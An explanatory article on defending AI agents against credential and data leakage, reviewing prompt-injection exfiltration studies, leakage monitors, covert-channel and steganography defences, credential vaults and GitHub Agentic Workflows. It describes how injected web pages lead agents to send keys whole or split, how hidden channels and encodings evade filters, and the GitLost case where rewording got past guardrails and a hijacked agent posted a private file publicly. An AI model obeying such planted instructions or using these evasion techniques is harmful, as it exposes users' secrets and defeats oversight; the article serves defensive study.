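*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found that the attacker first targeted agentkit, a toolkit that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase publishes so that AI agents can act on a blockchain. The attacker gained write access to the project less than two hours before the wider attack, but could not use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages. No agent took part in the attack, but an agent that read one of the affected logs to diagnose a fault would have brought the encoded secrets into its model's context.

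### Secrets divided among several requests

A filter that examines each request separately may not recognise a key if each request carries only a quarter of it. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silent Egress* with an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The user always asked for a summary of a web page that contained an instruction to send the user's API key to another address. The key was in the model's context in plain text.

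The researchers put the instruction in one of four places on the page, sent the agent to the page either directly or through redirects, and told it to send the key either whole or in four parts. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The agent contacted the attacker's address in 423 of them (88%), and in 95% of the successful attacks its reply to the user looked normal. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, it never contacted that address.

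| | Whole key | Key in four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 240 | 240 |
| Runs with a request to the attacker | 238 (99%) | 185 (77%) |
| Runs with sensitive data in the first request | 232 (97%) | 63 (26%) |

The share in the last row, which Lan and colleagues call Leak@1, fell by 73%. Part of this drop came from failed attacks, because the model sent nothing in 55 of the runs with the more complicated instruction. Among runs with at least one request, the share fell from 97% to 34%, or by about 65%.

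The published figures are also inconsistent. Leak@3 is the share of runs with sensitive data in any of the first three requests, so it cannot be lower than Leak@1, but for divided keys the study reports a Leak@3 of 15.8% and a Leak@1 of 26.3%. At least one of these figures must be wrong or follow a different definition, which makes the 73% uncertain too. The researchers also define a measure of how often all four parts arrived but give no result for it, so it is unclear how often an attacker could have reassembled the key.

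### Prompt rules, content filters and an allowlist

Lan and colleagues compared defences on the simplest version of the attack, with the whole key in one request and the instruction in the body of the page. Each defence had 30 runs:

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Rule in the prompt against obeying web pages | 67% | 67% |
| Tags that mark the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
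| Rule and tags together | 57% | 57% |
| Destination allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" and "token" | 23% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All defences together | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist gives the clearest result. The agent tried to send the key in every run, and the allowlist blocked every attempt, whatever the request contained. But the attacker's address was plainly outside the list. Lan and colleagues warn that real attackers can go through a compromised site on the list, or a permitted site that redirects visitors elsewhere.

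The rows for the two content filters are not a reliable measure of blocking. These filters check a request only after the agent has made it, so they should not change how often the agent tries. Yet attempts fell to 23% with the word filter and to zero with the entropy filter, which therefore had nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values while such a filter is active, but they describe nothing that would reveal the filter to the model. They also suggest that the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the key, which would explain why the word filter rarely reacted. If so, those requests should have reached the attacker, but the study recorded none that did.

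The study's example key, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, raises further doubts. By the entropy formula given earlier, it has about 3.85 bits per character, so a filter with the study's threshold of 4.0 should let it through. The key also contains "secret" and "api_key", two of the strings the word filter looks for. Real keys seldom contain such words, so the word filter would probably do worse on them.

It's plausible that dividing a key defeats simple filters, but Lan and colleagues did not test any filter against divided keys. The 88% success rate also can't be used to predict results for other agents, because the test used one small model with a minimal prompt. In the larger competition described earlier, only about 3% of attempts succeeded.

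### Adding up leakage over a conversation

A monitor has to store earlier messages to recognise a secret split across several messages. SlotGuard's graph links the pieces of a secret before they reach the model, but a monitor can also check what the agent sends out. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes one such monitor, NIMBUS, which scores each of the agent's replies by how much it reveals and adds up the scores.

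To calculate a score, a trained model compares the reply with the agent's real secrets and with 16 sets of other secrets. It estimates the probability p that the reply belongs with the real set. The paper's formula then simplifies to:

`score = log₂(17 · p)`

If the reply reveals nothing, all 17 sets look equally likely, so p is 1/17 and the score is 0. If the reply clearly matches the real secrets, p is close to 1 and the score is close to log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. In the main test, NIMBUS had a budget of 10 bits. It removes suspicious parts of a reply when the total reaches 90% of the budget, and blocks the reply at 100%.

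No single reply can score more than 4.09, so the total cannot reach 10 before the third reply. NIMBUS therefore can't stop an agent from revealing a whole key at once, and Chauhan and Revankar leave that to other monitors. The score is also a rough estimate that can be too low, so an agent with a total of 10 may have revealed more than 10 bits.

The test used 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, and in each conversation four to eight turns leaked a little information. NIMBUS detected 90% of the conversations, on average at turn 9, and blocked nothing by mistake. A guard model that judged each turn separately detected 12%, and a search for planted canary secrets detected 6%. With so few conversations, NIMBUS's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The conversations it missed had leaked early and ended before the total leakage was high enough to trigger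 detection.

Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge two larger gaps. The monitor's total resets with each new conversation, so an attacker can spread a leak over several. The monitor also reads only the agent's replies, not the arguments of its tool calls, so it would have missed the attack in *Silent Egress*, which sent the key out in a web request. An operator could keep totals across conversations and score tool arguments too, but the researchers have not tested either change.

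NIMBUS doesn't need access to the internals of the agent's model, so it could work with a remote one. But it needs the real secrets for comparison, as does a filter that searches for known secrets.

### Reading the model's internal activity

If a model encodes a secret before sending it, a text filter may detect neither the secret nor the encoding. Some research monitors instead examine the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes for each token on the way to its output. These monitors need direct access to the running model. An inspection proxy receives only text, so it can't use them, and neither can a customer who uses a model through another company's service.

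Chauhan and Revankar trained a credential probe, a small classifier that looks for signs that the model is about to use a secret. It reads the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model produces any output. These states can reflect both a secret and a hostile instruction that comes after it. The hidden states at the secret itself cannot reflect the later instruction, because the model processes text from left to right.

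The probe measures how far the hidden states in the later layers differ from their usual values on 500 harmless prompts, and a small network turns these distances into a verdict. On Qwen 7B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.998, while searching the output for exact secrets reached 0.73. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

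In a broader test on prompts from public attack collections, the combinations compared as follows:

| Monitors | Attacks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Credential probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| All monitors except the probe | 71% | 0.8% |
| All monitors | 94% | 1.8% |

The middle row shows what is still available for a remote model. Chauhan and Revankar caution that these are laboratory results, obtained when they knew where each credential was in the prompt. They have not tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another.

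In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that a model's hidden states change in a similar way whether it is writing hexadecimal, shifting letters or hiding a message in the first letters of lines. They trained a probe on eight of nine kinds of encoding and tested it on the ninth, holding out each in turn. The average AUC was between 0.975 and 1.000, depending on the model. A monitor of this kind can therefore recognise the act of encoding even when no filter has a decoder for the encoding used.

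An agent can also have a tool encode the text, and MIRAGE's first reading misses this because the model doesn't do the encoding itself. MIRAGE therefore takes a second reading at the end of the prompt, which tends to be high if the model is about to encode the text itself and low if it is about to use a tool.

Revankar and colleagues tested both readings on a Qwen 7B agent with five tools and credentials in its prompt, using 81 attacks and 45 harmless tasks. Together, the readings had an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.518 for a method that measured how predictable the output text was. At fixed thresholds, MIRAGE flagged 69 of the 81 attacks. The model refused 27 attacks, so those leaked nothing. MIRAGE caught 50 of the other 54, which could have leaked a secret. The first reading caught 31 of them, and the second caught 19 more.

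MIRAGE's false-positive rate depends heavily on the model. It flagged none of the harmless tasks involving encodings, such as explaining base64, with Qwen 7B, but 18.8% with Mistral 7B and all of them with Phi-3.5. The researchers attribute this to the models, because in Phi-3.5 the probe cannot separate the hidden states produced by explaining an encoding from those produced by secretly encoding a credential. Adding 200 harmless examples to the calibration reduced Mistral's rate to about 5%. An operator would have to repeat this test for every new model, and it matters most for coding agents because they routinely handle encodings.

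The researchers also tried to evade MIRAGE with 120 specially written prompts. At the default threshold, none both escaped detection and produced text that a recipient could decode. The researchers stress that a more persistent attacker might still succeed.

### Hidden channels in ordinary output

A message can carry hidden data without containing an encoded string. For example, a sender and a receiver can agree that one of two synonyms means 0 and the other means 1. Spacing, the order of fields in a JSON object, or the time between messages can carry bits in the same way. A destination allowlist doesn't stop this if the receiver can read what the agent sends to a permitted address.

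*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to destroy covert channels rather than recognise each hidden message. Its ten stages put outgoing text into a standard form, limit how much suspicious data it may contain, and control when messages leave. The monitor needs no access to the model.

For each destination, the monitor also keeps a budget of suspicious bits that refills at a fixed rate. At six bits per character, the base64 form of Amazon's sample key would take up to 168 bits from the budget. When the budget runs out, the monitor can delay or block further suspicious messages.

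To measure how much still gets through, Metere hid random bits in messages, passed them through the monitor and tried to recover them. The measure is the mutual information between the hidden bit X and the recovered bit Y:

`I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]`

Here p(x,y) is how often a particular pair of hidden and recovered bits occurs, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each value occurs by itself. For random bits, the result is 1 if the receiver recovers every bit correctly and 0 if the recovered bits are unrelated to the hidden ones. Each text channel had 20 trials:

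| Hidden channel | Capacity removed by default | With every stage enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, direction controls, lookalikes, order of JSON fields | 100% | 100% |
| Number of spaces or punctuation marks, synonyms, base64 | 0% | 100% |
| Time between messages | Not tested | 100% |

By default, the monitor only logs the channels in the second row, though it logged them in every trial. Metere reports an average default reduction of 60.2%, but the nine separate channels with a default figure average 55.6%. The average matters little, because an attacker would choose a channel that is still open.

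Full enforcement closed every text channel tested, but Metere did not measure how much harmless traffic it damages. Collapsing repeated spaces, for example, would break Python code, which depends on indentation. Replacing lookalike letters, one of the default stages, can damage Russian text, so the defaults are less harmless than Metere suggests. Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the monitor, and wrote the test channels, so an independent attacker might find others.

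Images can hide much more data than text. The monitor rounds every colour value to one of 64 levels, which removes data from the two lowest bits and changes each value by at most 2 out of 255. It can't remove all the information in an image's average brightness without ruining the picture, so by default it limits this channel to three bits per image. Some leakage is unavoidable, because an agent can always signal one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

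### Cleaning characters and rewriting sentences

Unicode cleaning removes only data that depends on unusual characters. *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) hid messages in 104 responses from two language models in three ways: in invisible characters, in synonyms and in the model's choice of each token. Cleaning destroyed every message hidden in invisible characters and left all the others intact.

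To remove the others, the researchers had a small language model rewrite the text. They compared rewriting every response with rewriting only those that a detector flagged. The table shows how many of the 104 messages of each kind the receiver could no longer recover in full:

| | Every response treated | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in invisible characters | 104 | 104 | 104 |
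| Messages in token choices | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Messages in synonyms | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Clean responses altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Rewriting works well, but the detector often fails to trigger it. With the cautious setting, 103 of the 104 synonym messages never reach the rewriter, so a better rewriter would not help. The sensitive setting catches far more of them but rewrites a third of the clean responses.

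Rewriting everything may be acceptable for a chat reply, but it works as badly for tool arguments as for source code. Dimgba and Williams also judged the quality of the rewritten text only with automatic measures, using the same model that did the rewriting.

The synonym messages carried only one to four bits per response. The 16 unknown characters of an AWS key ID contain about 83 bits, so an attacker would need at least 21 responses to send them. That gives a monitor time to add up the leakage and react, if it can detect such small amounts. Token choices carry one bit each, so a single long response could hold the whole key ID. But this method requires control over the program that runs the model, or a way to replace its responses, and a planted web page gives an attacker neither.

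### What Pipelock prevents in each mode

Pipelock's own documentation, as reproduced on Glama, distinguishes attacks that it prevents from those that it only detects or logs:

| Attack | Strict mode | Balanced mode (default) | Audit mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shell command sends a secret to an outside site | Prevented | Prevented | Logged |
| Secret in a URL | Prevented | Detected | Logged |
| Base64-encoded secret in a URL | Prevented | Detected | Logged |
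| Secret in DNS lookups | Prevented | Detected | Logged |
| Secret in several pieces | Prevented | Detected | Logged |
| Encrypted secret in a URL | Prevented | Logged if entropy flags it | Logged |

In the default mode, Pipelock claims to prevent only one of the six attacks. Its defence is weakest against encrypted secrets. Anyone can encrypt a value with the attacker's public key, but only the attacker can decrypt it, so repeated decoding won't recover the secret. The filter can only detect that the text looks random, as does much harmless data.

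Strict mode prevents all six by blocking web requests to any address not on a list of permitted services. The documentation concludes that no exfiltration channel remains through the proxy itself, which is true only if an attacker can't read anything the agent sends to a permitted service. If the list includes GitHub, a hijacked agent could post a secret in a public comment there. Strict mode also prevents web browsing, so the agent in the running example could no longer fetch the page its user wants summarised.

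## Can the secret be kept from the agent altogether?

### How credential injection works

The agent in the running example has an API key that it doesn't need for summarising a web page. The simplest protection is to remove the key from its environment. Even when a task does require the paid service, the agent doesn't have to hold the key, because a trusted component can add it to the request after the request has left the agent. This method, credential injection, works as follows:

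1. An operator puts the key in a vault, a protected store for secrets. The vault also records the service's address and where in a request the service expects the key.
2. The agent receives only a name for the connection.
3. To use the service, the agent names the connection and writes a request without a key.
4. A trusted component outside the agent's container compares the destination with the stored address.
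5. If they match, the component adds the key and sends the request.
6. The component returns the service's response to the agent.

If a planted instruction tells the agent to send the key to some website, the agent can't, because it doesn't have the key. If the agent asks the component to contact that website, the component doesn't add the key, because the website's address doesn't match the one the key is meant for.

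Redaction has to recognise a key after it has appeared in a message. Injection needs no patterns or decoders for the keys in the vault, and its protection doesn't depend on whether the agent encodes, splits or encrypts what it sends. It also can't mistake a commit ID for a key. Daytona's placeholders, described earlier, work similarly, except that the agent handles a stand-in for each secret.

The drawback is that an operator has to set up every service correctly, and services differ in how they expect to receive a key.

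### The Corvic experiments

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a commercial system of this kind. All five work for Corvic AI, which makes the product.

They ran Python code in the product's isolated environment and gave it access to one connection at a time. One experiment used FRED, a service for economic data, and the other used GitHub. The researchers made 16 checks, or probes, and decided beforehand what result each should have. The main ones were:

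| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Request to GitHub, with no credential in the code | GitHub accepted it as coming from a logged-in user |
| Search of 20 environment variables | No credential |
| Search of 12 common locations for credential files | None of the files existed |
| Requests to three echo services, which send back whatever they receive | No credential in the replies |
| Request to OpenAI, which had no connection in the vault | OpenAI rejected it for lack of a credential |
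| Requests to two internal addresses that supply credentials to cloud computers | No answer within six seconds |

The GitHub request is the positive control, showing that the vault adds a credential where it should. Without it, an environment with no network access would also have passed the leak tests. The requests to the echo services and OpenAI are negative controls, which show that the vault does not add the credential everywhere.

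All 16 probes gave the expected result, but the FRED connection failed. FRED requires the key in the URL, and the vault was set to put it in a header, so FRED responded that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues counted this separately, as a functional fault rather than a security fault.

The fault also weakens the FRED experiment as evidence about leaks. FRED would have sent the same reply if the vault had added no key, so the clean echoes don't show that the vault withheld a key it could have sent. The GitHub experiment is more convincing because its connection demonstrably worked and still revealed nothing to two echo services or to OpenAI.

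Kenney and colleagues warn that 16 hand-picked probes can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They did not test redirects, login token renewal, browser tools or a permitted service under an attacker's control. A component that followed a redirect with the key still attached would send the key to another host. The researchers searched for credentials using known patterns, which can miss unfamiliar formats, and they did not verify how the vault encrypts its contents. The probes were also fixed requests, not the actions of a hijacked agent. The researchers consider a standard prompt-injection benchmark the most valuable next test.

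### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines isolated credentials with several other defences. Developers describe a task, such as sorting bug reports, in ordinary language, and an agent carries it out on GitHub Actions. The product became generally available on 28 October 2026, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*.

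GitHub wanted these agents to have no access to secrets at all. The credentials are in the following places:

| Credential | Location | What the agent can do without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Token for the model service | A separate proxy | Send requests to the model |
| Token for reading from GitHub | The container of GitHub's MCP server | Read issues and code |
| Permission to write to GitHub | Jobs that start after the agent has finished | Propose comments and code changes |

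GitHub's *Security Architecture* gives the order in which the layers act:

1. Before any run, a compiler checks the workflow's settings. It also ties each reusable action to an exact commit ID. If attackers later move a version label, as in the tj-actions attack, the workflow still runs the old code.
2. When an event such as a new issue starts the workflow, the system checks the role and permissions of the person behind it.
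3. The system cleans the text of the event. It normalises lookalike letters, removes control characters, makes HTML tags harmless and replaces links to unlisted domains with "(redacted)". It also cuts off text beyond 0.5 MB or 65,000 lines.
4. The agent runs with read-only permissions. A firewall limits it to a list of domains, and the MCP gateway withholds GitHub content from people with too little standing in the project. The system stores any comment or code change the agent proposes instead of publishing it.
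5. When the agent has finished, a redaction step searches the saved files for the exact values of the workflow's secrets. It replaces each one with its first three characters and asterisks. This happens even if the run failed.
6. The job uploads the files, and a second agent without write permission examines them.
7. Separate jobs with write permission publish what has passed, up to a set number of changes.

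The second agent looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the workflow stops without publishing anything if this agent finds a threat, or if the check itself fails. By default the second agent uses the same AI engine as the first, so an instruction that misled the first might also mislead the second.

By the time redaction runs, a secret that the agent read from a file has already reached the model's provider, and the agent may have sent it to a permitted website. Redaction protects the logs and the proposed changes. It searches only for secrets that the workflow's settings mention, and it misses encoded copies because it needs an exact match. It also leaves the first three characters of a secret visible. These reveal little about a long-term AWS key ID, which always starts with AKIA, but they are more than a third of an eight-character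 password.

Unlike the filters in earlier sections, the gateway's filter in step 4 checks who wrote an item and whether a maintainer has endorsed it, not how it is worded, so an outsider gains nothing by disguising the text. GitHub says that by default, agents in public repositories receive only merged changes and items from owners, members, collaborators and a few other trusted sources, while private repositories have no such filter. An agent that sorts bug reports from the public has to read what strangers write, so its owner must lower the threshold. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* adds that the filter accepts items from an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account.

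The protections do not extend to workflows with direct write permission or to custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). GitHub also warns against relying on the model proxy to distinguish between callers inside the agent's container, so a hostile program there might be able to use the model service without seeing the token.

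### A proxy for healthcare agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a similar design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit in March 2026 showed the need for this design when it found 12 API keys in one agent's shell settings. On two machines, every program could read the file with the agent's stored credentials, and a third machine exposed a key for Amazon's AI service. The company fixed these problems the same day, but some less serious ones, such as tokens in scattered files, remained.

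In the new design, a helper container next to each agent holds the credentials. To call the model, the agent sends a request without a key to a local address. The helper adds the key, forwards the request to the provider and returns the response. It also limits the size, frequency and destination of requests. Separate network rules give each type of agent its own allowlist. Development agents, for example, can reach only Anthropic, GitHub and the project-management service Linear.

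The paper's summary presents this system as deployed, but a later section calls it the "current migration target". The newest version of the agents' machines, from 9 March, still kept credentials in local files and had no per-agent allowlists. The audit therefore shows the need for a credential proxy but doesn't measure how well one works. The paper also refers to a 90-day deployment, although the first version of the machines dates from 3 February 2026 and the paper dates from March.

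One of the allowlists lets the company's security-audit agents contact Google Cloud's metadata address, which can issue cloud credentials to programs that request them. An agent could therefore obtain a credential that had never been in the helper container. Kenney and colleagues, by contrast, checked that their environment could not reach this kind of address.

### The trusted component as a target

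Injection moves secrets out of many agents and into one component. This component is easier to defend than an agent because it does not follow instructions in web pages, but a break-in there does more damage than a break-in at one agent. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, an AI platform that disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets for applications it hosted.

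A component that adds credentials may also see the rest of the agent's traffic. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) examines routers that pass agents' requests to model providers and attach the provider's key. The router handles every prompt, response, tool input and tool output in plain text, and the agent cannot tell whether the router has changed a response. An operator who uses another company's router therefore has to trust that company with the whole conversation.

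### What injection leaves open

Several risks remain even if the vault works perfectly, and redaction can reduce some of them:

| Remaining risk | What redaction can do |
|---|---|
| A hijacked agent misuses a permitted connection | Very little, unless the agent sends a recognisable secret through it |
| A file or tool result contains a key | Remove the key if the filter recognises it |
| A user pastes a key into the chat | Remove the key before the message reaches the model |
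| A service repeats the injected key in its response | Remove it with an exact search, because the trusted component knows the value |
| The agent publishes private text | Remove details with a fixed format, such as card numbers, but not most prose |
| The agent publishes private images | Nothing, if the filter reads only text |

Kenney and colleagues scored some of these risks before and after adding a vault, on a scale that goes up to 25. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a key pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions. These scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible because hiding a key does not reduce the permissions it grants.

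### Misusing a permitted connection

An attacker can get an agent to leak private data without stealing a credential. *GitLost*, published in July 2026 by Levi, a researcher at Noma Security, describes such an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. The workflow read newly assigned issues, could reply with a comment, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi opened an issue in the public repository that looked like a request from a sales manager. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. Levi got past GitHub's guardrails against this by varying the wording.

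The credentials never leaked. The file that did leak was ordinary text, so there was no secret to redact. An allowlist blocked every leak in *Silent Egress*, but it would not have helped here, because the data went to GitHub, where the agent was supposed to post its comments.

Narrower permissions would have stopped the attack. According to GitHub, the tools can read only the current repository and public ones by default, and the owner has to supply an extra token for other private repositories. The owner of a workflow that answers strangers in public should leave that token out. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports similar advice from Noma, which also recommends restricting what agents can post publicly.

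Where an agent does need broad access, Kenney and colleagues recommend checking each action outside the model and asking a person to approve deletions, payments and publication. To catch a leak, that person would have to notice the private text in a polite reply.

### Secrets that were never in the vault

A vault protects only the secrets stored in it, and many are elsewhere. Kenney and colleagues cite GitGuardian's count of about 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub during 2024. Some of these may no longer work or be false alarms, but an agent that reads a lot of code will come across live keys, and each one enters the model's context unless a filter removes it first.

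For this reason, GitHub isolates secrets and also scans for them. In August 2025, it announced that its MCP server would inspect tool calls involving public repositories, both when an agent reads and when it writes (GitHub, 2025).

Kenney and colleagues also recommend blocking messages in which a user pastes a key and offering to set up a vault connection instead. They would redact login headers, cookies and signed web addresses from logs, because the trusted component handles real credentials and its own logs can leak them.

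### Private data that are not credentials

Agents can also publish private data without an attacker. Developers often ask a coding agent to summarise its changes and attach screenshots for review. Glow's *PixelLeak* reported in September 2026 that agents had put more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public GitHub pages. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the images included billing records.

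A vault is irrelevant to secrets in images, and a text filter receives only encoded image data. Extracting the words from each image first would let the filter find a visible key or card number. It would not help with a screenshot of an unreleased product, which may contain nothing that a pattern can match.

Another approach tracks where data came from instead of recognising what they contain. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes a system that labels everything the agent reads with who may see it, passes the labels on to anything the agent produces from it, and checks them before each tool call. In the GitLost attack, the private file would have been labelled as visible only to the organisation's members. The system could then have blocked the public comment or asked a person about it, even if the agent had paraphrased or encoded the file.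 When GitHub Next described its content filter, GitHub already labelled data from private repositories in this way but did not yet use the labels to prevent leaks.

Labels are deliberately cautious, so once an agent has read one private file, the system has to treat everything the agent writes afterwards as private, including a harmless reply to a bug report. A trusted program could remove the private parts and relax the label, but safety would again depend on how reliably that program detects them.
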